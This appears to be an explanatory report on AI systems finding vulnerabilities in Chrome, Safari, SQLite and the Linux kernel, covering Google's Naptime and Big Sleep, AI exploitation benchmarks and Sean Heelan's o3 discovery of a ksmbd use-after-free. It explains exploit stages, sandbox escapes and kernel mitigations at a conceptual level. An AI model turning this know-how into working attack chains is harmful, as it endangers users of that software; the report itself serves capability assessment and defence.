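# What AI-discovered browser and kernel vulnerabilities show about the ability to build full exploits

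## How a browser or kernel is attacked, and where finding a flaw comes in

A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let someone break a security rule, for example by reading another user's files. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability to break such a rule. Since late 2024, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in some of the most heavily tested software: the SQLite database, the engines inside the Chrome and Safari browsers, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and all Android phones. A vulnerability is a zero-day while the software's makers don't know about it. It becomes an n-day once they do, by which time they have usually released a fix.

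An AI system that finds a real flaw in Chrome or Linux has often shown little of the ability needed to take over a machine. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a collection of exploitation tasks for AI systems, calls a vulnerability "not yet an attack". Turning one into an attack takes several distinct pieces of work, and in a modern browser some of them require the attacker to find more flaws.

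### From a flaw to running code

Websites send programs written in JavaScript, which Chrome runs using an engine called V8. V8 is written mostly in C++, a language that does not by itself stop a program from writing past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data. In a 2024 post, V8's developers illustrated this danger with an invented flaw. Their example function goes through a list of values and replaces certain numbers with words. At each position, it checks that the position is within the list, converts the value there to a number, and then writes the replacement. But the conversion can run code from the web page, and that code can shorten the list. The function does not check again, so it writes to memory that the list no longer occupies. The developers say this pattern has mostly died out, but it is still a good guide to how an attack on a current flaw proceeds.

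An attacker first has to *reach* the faulty code, which here means writing a page that makes the browser call the function. The page then has to *trigger* the flaw by supplying a value whose conversion shortens the list, so that the browser writes outside it. An input that does this is a proof of concept, and often it only crashes the program. According to *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, most crashes do not indicate vulnerabilities, in part because the browser deliberately stops itself in situations such as running out of memory.

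A crash is also of little use to an attacker who wants to control the program, because it ends the program. The attacker instead tries to arrange memory so that the stray write lands on a neighbouring object, ideally one that stores its own size or location. Once that stored value is false, ordinary JavaScript can use the object to repeatedly read and write memory that should be out of bounds, at places the attacker chooses. A reliable, controlled ability like this is called a primitive. In current versions of Chrome, it reaches only an isolated region of memory that holds JavaScript data, so at this stage the attacker has a *confined primitive*.

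A *general primitive* lets an attacker read and write anywhere in the process (the running program and its memory). To get one, the attacker must break out of the fenced region and learn where the program's code and data are. Operating systems place these at unpredictable addresses each time the program starts, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). An attacker who can write anywhere but doesn't know the addresses will mostly cause crashes, so exploits usually leak addresses first.

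An attacker with a general primitive can achieve *code execution* by overwriting one of the stored addresses that determine which instructions the program runs next, so that it runs the attacker's instructions instead. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades AI systems on these five steps under slightly different names. It runs the V8 engine without the browser around it, so its scale ends at code execution. In a real browser, the attacker's code is still inside a process that Chrome has locked down, and must still get into the rest of the machine, a step called *crossing the outer boundary*.

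An AI system that reads the source code and correctly reports the missing check in the invented function has taken none of the six steps, though it has probably worked out how to take the first. If it also supplies a proof of concept, it has taken two of them.

### Chrome's two boundaries

A sandbox is a boundary that confines compromised code. Chrome has a V8 sandbox around JavaScript memory and a process sandbox around the process that handles the page.

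V8's developers built the sandbox because attackers kept getting in through V8. Every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and V8's developers attribute 60% of those initial flaws to V8. The usual remedies for memory corruption do not work well there. To run JavaScript quickly, V8 compiles it into machine code as it runs, and if the compiler wrongly removes a safety check, that machine code will corrupt memory. Rewriting the compiler in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not help, because a compiler with no memory errors of its own can still produce unsafe code. The sandbox is therefore designed to contain the damage. Inside it, V8 stores locations as distances from the start of a reserved region, so an attacker who falsifies a distance still ends up somewhere in that region. References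 to anything outside go through a table that the attacker cannot alter from within. The sandbox slows the browser by about 1% or less on typical workloads.

V8's current documentation assumes that an attacker can already change anything inside the sandbox and read memory outside it. Only corrupting memory outside the sandbox counts as a breach. The sandbox is therefore designed to withstand an attacker who has built a confined primitive, and that attacker needs another flaw to corrupt memory outside it. The flaw might be in code outside the sandbox that relies on a number stored inside it, such as a count of an object's properties, without checking whether the attacker has changed it.

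The process sandbox is older and works differently. Chrome runs as many processes. A renderer process turns a site's code into a visible page, while a privileged browser process manages the others and handles files and the rest of the system. Chromium's design document, *Sandbox*, tells developers to treat sandboxed code as malicious almost from the moment it starts. On Windows, which the document covers in detail, a renderer cannot use the clipboard or start another program, and the operating system denies it access to nearly every file. The renderer gets what it needs from the browser process. On Linux, Chromium adds a filter on system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel.

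An attacker who can run code in a renderer can try to escape the sandbox through a flaw in the browser process, which has to accept messages from renderers, or through another process with more privileges. The attacker can also target the operating system. Chromium's designers acknowledge that a bug in the operating system's security checks would let malware past the sandbox, and Chromium lists kernel memory corruption among the ways to escape from a compromised renderer.

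This is why one flaw is now rarely enough. Slides from the OffensiveCon talk *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024) show the typical attack through V8 as a V8 bug, then a V8 sandbox bug, then a Chrome sandbox bug. A full chain is an exploit that joins several flaws in this way to cross every boundary between the attacker's starting point and control outside the sandbox or in the kernel. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a recent one with the same three stages. A memory flaw in the browser process that a web page can reach directly would be enough on its own, and Chromium rates such a flaw "critical", its highest level. Code execution inside the sandbox is rated only "high", as is a sandbox escape that first needs a compromised renderer, but a chain of the two is critical.

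Finding flaws therefore matters at more than one point in an attack on a browser. An AI system that is good at it could in principle find the flaws needed to cross each boundary, as long as they are of the right sort. A bug in the browser process, for example, is no use for an escape if a renderer cannot reach it. Researchers can also look for these flaws separately. V8 has a testing mode that gives them full read and write access inside the V8 sandbox, so they can look for ways out without first finding a V8 flaw. Someone who reports a V8 sandbox escape may thus not have built an exploit that gains this access, and would still need to combine the escape with one.

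Google's payments for vulnerability reports give a rough idea of how much harder each step of an attack is than the one before. In early 2025, Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $10,000 for a good report that demonstrated memory corruption in a sandboxed renderer, up to $50,000 for a controlled write there, and up to $55,000 for code execution. Outside the sandbox, the corresponding limits were $35,000, $90,000 and $250,000. These sums also reflect a report's value to Google, so they don't measure difficulty alone, but the large increase from memory corruption to a controlled write matches the order of the steps. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reported that Google had ended its extra rewards for code execution and for read and write primitives in the renderer, but still offered up to $250,000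 for a full chain. SecurityWeek linked the cut to a surge in submissions produced with AI.

### The Linux kernel

The kernel runs beneath every other program on a machine. It allocates memory, controls the hardware and enforces what each user may do, so whoever controls it controls the machine. In a remote attack, the attacker has no account and can only send data over a network, hoping that some part of the kernel mishandles it. In local privilege escalation, the attacker starts with an ordinary account, or a program they can already run, and gains administrator or kernel privileges on the same machine. Local attackers can reach most of the kernel's code through system calls, but only a small part of it handles data that remote attackers can send.

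The kernel's defenders mainly plan for local attackers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* takes as its worst case an unprivileged local attacker who can read and write any kernel memory, though it notes that many real bugs give less access. Local privilege escalation can also be the last step of a browser attack, since a compromised renderer is a program the attacker controls. Only some kernel flaws can be used this way, because the system call filter stops a renderer from reaching much of the kernel.

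Kernel exploitation follows the same steps as browser exploitation. A flaw may at first let an attacker write only a few bytes beyond one kernel object, and the attacker has to work up from there to a general primitive over kernel memory. But the kernel has no equivalent of the V8 sandbox around its own data, so an attacker with a general primitive has already crossed the boundary between users and the system. The attacker can often skip code execution and change the kernel's record of who owns a process. A single flaw can therefore be enough for local privilege escalation on Linux, whereas an attack on Chrome through V8 usually needs two or three.

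The kernel is still not easy to attack. It has its own version of address randomisation, KASLR, which changes the kernel's location in memory each time the machine starts. *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (Cook, 2017) classes such defences as probabilistic, meaning that they rely on the attacker lacking some piece of information and fail if a flaw exposes it. As the Linux kernel documentation points out, KASLR makes leaks more valuable, and a bug that only discloses a kernel address may provide the information an exploit was missing. Deterministic defences do not depend on a secret. For example, the kernel can mark its own code as read-only, and with help from the processor it can refuse to run instructions that a user's program has left in that program's memory.

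An attacker's ability to reach a flaw may depend on a system setting. Linux lets a process create a user namespace, a private view of the system in which it holds an administrator's powers without gaining them over the real machine. The process can then mount file systems or create virtual networks, which exposes kernel code that ordinary users could not otherwise call. Some systems restrict the feature for that reason. This restriction and KASLR are the two kernel defences that Wang and colleagues can switch on or off. They also keep the data that an AI system must steal on a disk that a namespace's administrator cannot read, so that only escalation to kernel power counts as success. An exploit that depends on user namespaces may fail on a machine that restricts them, so the setting matters when judging any claimed kernel exploit.

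### Fuzzing, and two meanings of "hardened"

When testers find a flaw in such software, it is usually long before anyone tries to attack the software. For years their main tool has been fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds the software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a continuous fuzzing service for open-source projects, and syzbot, which does the same for the Linux kernel. Fuzzers work best with sanitizers, extra checks that developers build into a test version of a program. A small write to the wrong place in memory often has no visible effect, but a sanitizer stops the program at the first illegal use of memory and records where it happened.

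A sanitizer report is therefore good evidence that an input triggers a bug, but it is no evidence about the later steps of an attack, because the program halts where those steps would begin. Wang and colleagues took programs from OSS-Fuzz and had to rebuild each one without sanitizers before an exploit was possible. Lee and Brumley write that a fuzzer can trigger a bug, but they call turning that trigger into an exploit "an entirely separate skill" that requires a deep understanding of how the program lays out its memory.

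Fuzzers don't find everything either. Lee and Brumley observe that bugs in V8's compilers rarely cause crashes, because the mistake is in the machine code that the compiler produces, and sanitizers miss it. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team says that fuzzing is still especially effective for bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code. The team runs it alongside AI systems that look for flaws by reading the source.

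People call software hardened when it is widely used, testers have audited and fuzzed it for years, and it ships with mitigations switched on. Mitigations are built-in defences, such as ASLR, that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. The word "hardened" covers two different properties: few easy flaws are left to find, and the remaining flaws are hard to exploit. The Linux kernel documentation lists "removing entire classes of bugs" and blocking exploitation methods as separate aims.

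A flaw that has survived years of testing was hard to find, at least with the methods of the time, but that doesn't show whether anyone can exploit it despite the mitigations. Suppose an AI system finds a use-after-free in Chrome's browser process, meaning that the program goes on using memory it has already given back. Fuzzers and human reviewers may have missed the flaw for fifteen years. But Chrome has a mitigation called MiraclePtr, which aims to make many such flaws impossible to exploit, and if it covers this one, Chromium files the report as an ordinary bug rather than a security issue. Google offers up to $250,128 for exploiting memory that MiraclePtr protects, on top of the reward for a full chain, according to Help Net Security's description of the April 2026 rules. A flaw can also be easy to find, perhaps because it is new, and still give the attacker a great deal of power.

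Chrome evidently had many more findable flaws than its testing record suggested, so the claim that few easy flaws are left needs some care. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. One of them, found by Google's AI tools, had been in the code for over 13 years and would have let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files. Finding a flaw in Chrome in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of unusual skill than it would have been in 2024.

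### What counts as a complete attack

The highest level of capability at issue is a full chain against current software with its default defences on. Google set similar terms in June 2023, when it offered triple rewards for such attacks on Chrome. According to the terms quoted in Vumetric's *Google triples rewards for Chrome sandbox escape chain exploits* (2023), the attack had to be fully remote, demonstrate control or code execution outside the sandbox, and work against a Beta, Stable or Extended Stable version that Google was distributing at the time.

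Much of the evidence about AI and exploitation comes from tests that omit one or more of these conditions. A test may run V8 outside the browser, switch off ASLR, or supply the flaw in advance along with the developers' fix. Such tests can still be informative about particular steps, and they are much easier to repeat than an attack on a live browser, but success in them does not show that an AI can complete the whole task. Reliability is a separate matter. Lee and Brumley note that their scores do not show whether an exploit would still work if the attacker were unsure which version the victim was running, or if memory were in a different state than in the test.

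An exploit chain that works against a current browser can include n-days. According to Google, a fix typically appears in Chrome's public source code weeks before it reaches the version most people use. During that gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out what the flaw was, and exploit it in a fully updated browser. Such an attack shows as much skill at the later steps as one built on zero-days, but less ability to find flaws.

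The corresponding standard for a Linux exploit is that it works on a current system as the distributor ships it, with KASLR and any namespace restrictions left on. A local privilege escalation that meets this standard is complete for an attacker who already has an account on the machine, but an attacker without one would still need another way in.

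## 2024 and 2025: Google's Big Sleep finds flaws in SQLite and browsers

Google did much of the early public work on using AI to find flaws in hardened software. From the start, its researchers usually counted a crash as success, so their records contain a good deal of evidence about the first two steps of an attack, reaching a flaw and triggering it, but very little about the later steps.

### Project Naptime

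Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-day vulnerabilities, began building tools for large language models in mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) presented the result as Project Naptime, in response to a discouraging finding from Meta. Meta had used its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark to test whether models could break small, artificially generated programs, and concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their current state. Glazunov and Brand attributed the poor results to the test, in which models received a whole source file and had to produce an input straight away, without writing out their reasoning or running anything.

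Naptime gave the model the tools a human researcher would use. A code browser showed the source of any function and listed the places that referred to it. A debugger ran the target program, paused it at chosen points and showed the values it held. The model could also write Python scripts to build precise inputs. When the model reported success, a separate controller checked this, typically by confirming that the program had crashed. The researchers ran many independent attempts because the models were poor at exploring several ideas within a single attempt.

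In one group of tests, the model had to overflow a buffer (a fixed stretch of memory) to make the program print a score it could not normally reach. Using Meta's prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.02 out of 1 on a single attempt and 0.20 with 20 attempts. With Naptime, those averages rose to 0.71 and 1.00. Repeated guessing alone achieved little, so most of the gain came from the tools and feedback.

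In a second group of tests, the model only had to crash the program. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with 20 attempts, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that it could crash some of the programs simply by entering an unexpected character. The character triggered an assertion, a check that deliberately stops the program when something supposedly impossible happens. Without that assertion, the score fell to 0.55.

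The two researchers were cautious about what this meant for real software. Every test contained a bug, and the input always arrived by the same route. In a large system, much of the work is deciding where to look and understanding how much an attacker can control. They expected that such tools would still need to improve substantially before they mattered to a security researcher's daily work.

### Variant analysis and the SQLite flaw

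Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. Its first real find came from variant analysis, which means studying a known flaw or a recent code change to find related flaws that the developers missed. According to Google Project Zero, attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and fuzzing was not catching them. Variant analysis also suited the models of the time because the agent starts with a concrete theory that a similar bug is probably nearby, which removes much of the ambiguity of open-ended research.

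The team tried this on SQLite, where another AI system, Team Atlanta's, had recently found a less serious bug. Staff collected recent changes to the code and removed the trivial ones. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the developers' description and the altered lines, and asked it to search the current code for related problems.

SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero, but one field that holds a column number can also hold −1, a sentinel, or special value, that stands for a row's built-in identifier. Big Sleep found a flaw in a function that did not allow for this value. The function is part of the `generate_series` extension, which presents a run of numbers as a table. It subtracted 1 from the column number to find a position in a short array, so −1 became −2, and the function would write to memory before the start of the array.

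The agent, running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, started from a change to how SQLite handles search conditions shared between the branches of an "or". It flagged the code as possibly mishandling these conditions and named two functions to examine, but the flaw was in a different function. Its first test, adapted from the developers' own, failed before reaching the relevant code because it needed an extension missing from that build. The agent read the error message, looked for an available extension and chose `generate_series`, and the program crashed a few steps later.

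Google Project Zero observed that the agent had been vague about what it was trying to trigger and had ended up reproducing a slightly different bug. The agent's explanation became much sharper after the crash, when it correctly traced the failure to the sentinel. So it needed to run the program and see what happened to discover the flaw, rather than deducing it from the source and then confirming it. Human researchers often work this way too.

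In the published run, the program crashed before the faulty write took place. The team had given the agent a debug build, a version for developers with checks called assertions switched on, and one of these stopped the program when it found a bad array position. Release builds leave that assertion out. When the team tested one, the write overwrote part of a stored address that the function would use moments later. The team called this "likely exploitable" and noted that the effect would vary with the compiler and its settings.

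Experienced people made that judgement by examining the flaw after the agent had finished, and they published no exploit. An attacker would also have needed a program that included the extension and ran database queries from outsiders. Whether the flaw could be exploited soon stopped mattering in practice, because SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report in early October 2024, before it had appeared in an official release.

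### Why fuzzing had missed it

The find was less impressive than it sounds for a program as thoroughly fuzzed as SQLite, which is among the most fuzzed in existence, because the flaw was in new code that the main fuzzers were not testing. OSS-Fuzz's setup did not include the `generate_series` function, so it could not have reached the flaw however long it ran. Another fuzzing setup did include the function, but in an older version without the bug.

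However, the flaw was not easy to find even for a fuzzer pointed at the right place. The team ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the same program that the agent had received, with starting examples that contained the relevant keywords. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 hours of processor time. Adding the keywords to its dictionary did not help either. AFL seemed to find the flaw quickly only when it started from an input very close to the one that caused the crash. Fuzzers usually favour inputs that make the program run new code, which did little to lead AFL to this flaw.

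AFL is also a weak comparison here, as the team acknowledged, because most of its random changes to a database query produce nonsense that SQLite rejects at once. The team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. So the experiment is decent evidence that an AI agent could find a flaw that existing testing had missed, but much weaker evidence that it could find flaws that other automated methods could not.

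### A flaw that attackers already knew

In July 2025, Google announced a second SQLite find, CVE-2025-6965. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) described the flaw as critical, known only to attackers and at risk of being exploited. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled a real-world attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

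In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not immediately tell what the flaw was. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google declined to say who the attackers were or what the clues were.

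How much credit the agent deserves depends heavily on the clues. If they identified the affected part of SQLite, the agent had far less left to find than if they only suggested that SQLite was the target. Joyce (2025) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a human in Big Sleep's place would have had to pore over two versions of the source code to spot the vulnerability. That sounds similar to variant analysis, in which a difference between versions directs the search. But Google released nothing comparable to its step-by-step account of the 2024 find, so it is hard to say more.

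This case gives better evidence than the first that the flaw was useful to an attacker, since attackers were apparently preparing to use it. But that evidence comes from the attackers' work and Google's intelligence about it. Google did not report that Big Sleep had written an exploit, and it didn't need one to get the flaw fixed. Joyce, who led Google's threat intelligence work, said her group had not yet seen anything like an "agentic attacker".

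### Big Sleep's browser finds

Big Sleep first appeared in browser release notes in August 2025. FreeBSD, an operating system project that reprints some of Chrome's notes, lists the first credit, for a flaw in ANGLE, which handles 3D graphics from web pages. *Google Chrome Stable Channel Updates*, a forum thread that reposts many of the notes, lists four more credits from August and September. Google credited the agent with two flaws in Chrome 141 (Google, 2025) and four in Chrome 142 (Google, 2025). A further V8 flaw followed in November, according to The Hacker News (2025).

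Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.1 and iPadOS 26.1* (2025) credits Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, the engine inside Safari. Apple (2025) also fixed these flaws in Safari for the Mac. Apple's *About the security content of Safari 26.2* (2025) credits Big Sleep with two more WebKit flaws, one jointly with the researcher Nan Wang. Apple does not rate severity, so the table gives its description of what malicious web content could do.

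| Release | Component | CVE number | Type of flaw | Rating or stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 139, August 2025 | ANGLE | 2025-8901 | Out-of-bounds write | High |
| | V8 | 2025-9132 | Out-of-bounds write | High |
| | ANGLE | 2025-9478 | Use-after-free | Critical |
| Chrome 140, September 2025 | V8 | 2025-10891, 2025-10892 | Integer overflow (a number too large for its storage) | High |
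| Chrome 141, September 2025 | V8 | 2025-11215 | Off-by-one error | Medium |
| | V8 | 2025-11219 | Use-after-free | Low |
| Chrome 142, October 2025 | V8 | 2025-12432 | Race (an error of timing) | High |
| | V8 | 2025-12433, 2025-12036 | "Inappropriate implementation" | High |
| | V8 | 2025-12441 | Out-of-bounds read | Medium |
| Chrome 142 update, November 2025 | V8 | 2025-13224 | Type confusion (treating data as the wrong kind) | 8.8 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale |
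| iOS 26.1 and Safari 26.1, November 2025 | WebKit | 2025-43429 | Buffer overflow | Crash |
| | WebKit | 2025-43430 | Faulty state management | Crash |
| | WebKit | 2025-43434 | Use-after-free | Crash |
| | WebKit | 2025-43431, 2025-43433 | Faulty memory handling | Memory corruption |
| Safari 26.2, December 2025 | WebKit | 2025-43535 | Faulty memory handling | Crash |
| | WebKit | 2025-46299 | Faulty memory initialisation | Disclosure of the app's internal state |

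One agent found these 19 flaws in about five months, which is a substantial record. Many are of the types that browser exploits begin with, but neither vendor reported an exploit for any of them.

The ANGLE use-after-free has Chrome's highest severity rating. Tenable's *CVE-2025-9478* (2025) reproduces the official description, in which a remote attacker could "potentially exploit heap corruption" with a crafted page. (The heap is memory that a program allocates and frees as it runs.) heise online's *Google Chrome* noted that Google had given few details, and inferred from the severity that attackers could probably run malicious code. That may be right, but a severity rating reflects what an attacker could gain if exploitation succeeded, and Google can assign one before anyone has built an exploit.

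The official wording also doesn't distinguish exploited flaws from the rest. In November 2025, Google fixed two type confusions in V8 together. Big Sleep had found one on 9 October. Google's Threat Analysis Group, which investigates state-backed hackers and spyware companies, reported the other on 12 November, and Google confirmed that an exploit for it existed in the wild. Security Affairs' *Google fixed the seventh Chrome zero-day in 2025* quotes the description of the exploited flaw, which contains the same "potentially exploit heap corruption" phrase.

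Apple's notes differ more visibly. In its notes for Safari 26.2, Apple warned that a use-after-free credited to the Threat Analysis Group could let web content run arbitrary code, and that someone might already have used it in a highly targeted attack. For Big Sleep's use-after-free, fixed in November, Apple mentioned only a crash. Big Sleep's flaw may be harder to exploit, or perhaps nobody had tried to exploit it.

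The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency provides a third set of labels. It labelled the first ANGLE flaw "Exploitation: none" in a record hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-10892* (2025) shows the same label for one of the V8 integer overflows. But the agency assessed the ANGLE flaw a day after Chrome's fix came out, and the V8 flaw within an hour of the CVE record's publication, so the labels are almost no evidence of whether a capable attacker could have exploited the flaws with more time.

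The size of a reward gives some indication of how far an outside researcher got in exploiting a flaw. The Chrome 142 notes list $55,000 for each of five V8 type confusions from Seunghyun Lee. That matches the most Google had offered earlier in the year for demonstrating code execution in a renderer, so Lee probably supplied more than a crash. Google pays no reward for Big Sleep's reports, and their entries read "N/A". Google also restricts access to bug details until most users have the fix, so the notes don't show whether Big Sleep gained an exploit primitive from any of the flaws it reported, or how much human help it had in finding them.

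### Chrome's own harness in 2026

All the Chrome flaws credited to Big Sleep in 2025 were in V8 and the graphics code. In early 2026, Google's Chrome security team built a new harness around Gemini to search more of the browser, and it found the 13-year-old sandbox escape mentioned earlier. An attacker could use that flaw to trick the browser process, which suggests a logic error rather than a memory error. If so, exploiting it would have taken less work, since there would be no memory corruption to turn into a primitive. The attacker would still have needed another flaw to compromise the renderer first.

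The team then extended the harness to work with models from different developers, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The harness now also draws on a knowledge base of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and the full history of its code. A separate "critic" agent reads files in which Chrome's developers explain which parts of the browser should distrust which others. The team also scans the same code repeatedly, because a model may find something on one run that it missed on another.

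The Chrome team's scans are in one respect further from exploitation than Naptime was. Naptime's agent ran its target in a debugger and had to produce a crash. As a safety measure, the Chrome team's AI studies source code only "at rest", on locked-down machines without general internet access, so even a very successful scan does not test whether the model could attack a running browser.

Google's published counts measure security fixes, not bugs discovered by AI. The 1,072 security bugs fixed in Chrome 149 and 150 include some reported by outsiders, who had sent in more reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. AI also sped up the fixing by drafting candidate patches for most vulnerabilities. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists another 370 security fixes for Chrome 151, released in July.

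The notes for Chrome 141 and 142 had listed only 21 and 26, but the comparison exaggerates the change. In 2025, Google grouped much of its internal work into a single entry for "various fixes" from audits, fuzzing and other efforts. By July 2026, it was listing internal finds individually but crediting them only to "Google", so readers can no longer tell whether an AI agent, a fuzzer or an employee found each one.

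Google's rewards to outside researchers suggest that the price of a newly found vulnerability has fallen. In August 2025, a researcher reported a critical use-after-free in Chrome's service worker code, which runs in the background for websites, and received $43,000. A year later, a critical use-after-free in WebGL, Chrome's interface for 3D graphics, earned $2,500, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for Chrome 153. But the reports may have differed in quality, and Google changed its reward rules between the two.

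Some of the vulnerabilities that Google's AI tools find never appear in release notes. Big Sleep and a related tool called CodeMender now check changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May 2026, they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including one that Google rated critical.

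## May 2025: a reasoning model finds a use-after-free in Linux file sharing

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had given some Linux kernel source code to o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, and asked it to look for flaws. Unlike Big Sleep, which could run SQLite and learn from the crash, o3 had no debugger, no code browser and no way to run a program. It could only write a report. One of its reports described a previously unknown flaw that depends on two threads (strands of a program that run at the same time) using the same memory. As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a flaw of that kind before.

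The code came from ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel. It shares files using SMB, the same network protocol Windows uses. Because ksmbd takes requests from the network, a memory flaw in it could, in principle, give a remote attacker control of the whole machine.

ksmbd is also younger and less tested than much of the kernel. Mišetić (2023), in *CVE-2023-0210*, called it still relatively new, since it had arrived with version 5.15, and noted that most Linux distributions did not build it in or switch it on by default. Researchers had already found similar flaws in it. Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session Race Condition Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2023) concerns missing locks in the code for logging off and closing files, and a Zero Day Initiative advisory of the same title (2024) concerns missing locks in session setup and logoff. (A lock makes one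 thread wait while another uses shared data.) So Heelan was looking in a place where an experienced researcher would expect more flaws of this type, and a find there is weaker evidence of unusual skill than one in older, busier kernel code. The kernel's mitigations still protect ksmbd, however, so its youth does not make exploits much easier to write.

### A test on a known flaw

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand. When OpenAI released o3, he tested it on a vulnerability he had already found, CVE-2025-37778. The flaw is in the code that logs users in through Kerberos, a system for proving identity across a network. For each logged-in client, ksmbd keeps a session record, which contains a pointer (a stored address) to a separate user record. If the client logs in again, ksmbd frees the old user record and calls a function that is supposed to provide a new one. Under some conditions the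 function returns without doing so. The session record then still points to the freed memory, and later code reads that memory as though it still held the user record.

Heelan thought this was a reasonable, moderately difficult test. A reader has to work out how a session becomes logged in, notice the path that leaves the session without a new user record, and find other code that keeps using the old one. He estimated that he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

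Heelan wanted to know how o3 would do inside an automated scanner, so he selected the code by a rule that a scanner could follow. In ksmbd, each SMB command has its own function, called a handler. He took the handler for session setup and the functions it calls, following the calls to a depth of three. He then added the code that receives requests and closes connections, which brought the total to about 3,300 lines. He chose a depth of three knowing that the flaw could not be understood with less, so the selection was not entirely blind.

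In his instructions to o3 (*system_prompt_uafs.prompt*), Heelan told it to look for use-after-free flaws. He told it to trace the path from where a request enters the code to where the flaw occurs, and to work out how an attacker would get past every condition on the way. He also told it that reporting nothing was better than reporting a false or hypothetical flaw. He did not ask for an exploit. Heelan had not measured whether any of this wording helped, and he compared using it to saying a prayer.

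Heelan ran the request 100 times. o3 found the Kerberos flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that the code contained no bug. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false. Those figures add up to 102, and he does not explain the discrepancy. Some runs may have produced more than one report.

Heelan gave the same task to two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. He described o3, which found it in 8 runs, as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this test. With counts this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five even if the two models were equally good. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is much harder to explain by chance.

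### A new flaw among the other reports

Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 the handlers for every SMB command at once, about 12,000 lines including the connection code. If o3 could handle that much code, a scanner could give it whole files. In another 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos flaw only once. But in the other outputs, Heelan found a report of a use-after-free he hadn't known about. It became CVE-2025-37899. NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) lists its publication date as 20 May.

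Heelan reports that o3 found the Kerberos flaw in 1 of the 100 larger runs, and he does not say how many runs found the new flaw. Some summaries, including Willison (2025), *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, mistakenly apply the 1-in-100 figure to the new flaw. Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, compared with about 1 to 3.5 in the smaller test, where o3 produced 8 true reports and 28 false ones. The extra code therefore made the useful reports much harder to pick out.

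### Two connections and one user record

SMB allows a client to "bind" a second connection to a session that it has already opened on a first. ksmbd can then work on requests from the two connections at the same time, in different threads. The new flaw arises when one of those requests is a logoff:

| Order | First connection | Second connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client logs in, and ksmbd creates a session record that points to a user record. | |
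| 2 | | The client binds this connection to the same session. |
| 3 | | A thread starts on a request, such as writing to a file, that will need the user record. |
| 4 | The client logs off. Another thread waits for unfinished requests, but only those on this connection. | The request is still in progress. |
| 5 | The logoff thread frees the user record. | The request is still in progress. |
| 6 | | The thread reads the user record from memory that the kernel may already have reused. |
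| 7 | The logoff thread clears the session's pointer to the user record. | |

ksmbd's developers had taken precautions against this sort of accident. The server counts how many threads are using a session record, so that it does not free the record too early, but it keeps no such count for the user record inside. The logoff code also waits for other work to finish, but does not check the second connection. Either precaution looks adequate to someone reading that part of the code with a single connection in mind.

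The last two steps can also happen in the opposite order. If the logoff thread clears the pointer before the other thread reads it, the other thread finds no address there, which causes a crash. o3's report covered both outcomes.

When Heelan read o3's report, he realised that his fix for the Kerberos flaw was not enough. He had proposed the obvious repair for a stale pointer, clearing it immediately after freeing the memory, and the kernel's developers had adopted it. The logoff code already did this but was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the record in the short interval between the freeing and the clearing. Clearing the pointer first would not be safe either, since the other thread might already have read the address.

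The inadequate Kerberos fix received its own vulnerability catalogue entry, which OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025) reproduces. Heelan's patch for the logoff flaw deletes four lines, so logging off no longer frees the user record. Kalashnikov, in *[PATCH 6.6] ksmbd*, later adapted the patch for an older kernel version.

Heelan went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw to see what fixes they suggested. Some contained the same mistake he had made, while others explained that a second connection would defeat the fix. Heelan had used session binding to reach an earlier ksmbd flaw but hadn't thought of it here. He concluded that he would "in theory" have done a better job with o3's help. He was less sure that he would have in practice, because there were so many false reports that he might not have read each one closely enough to spot the better fix.

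### What Heelan contributed, and what o3 did

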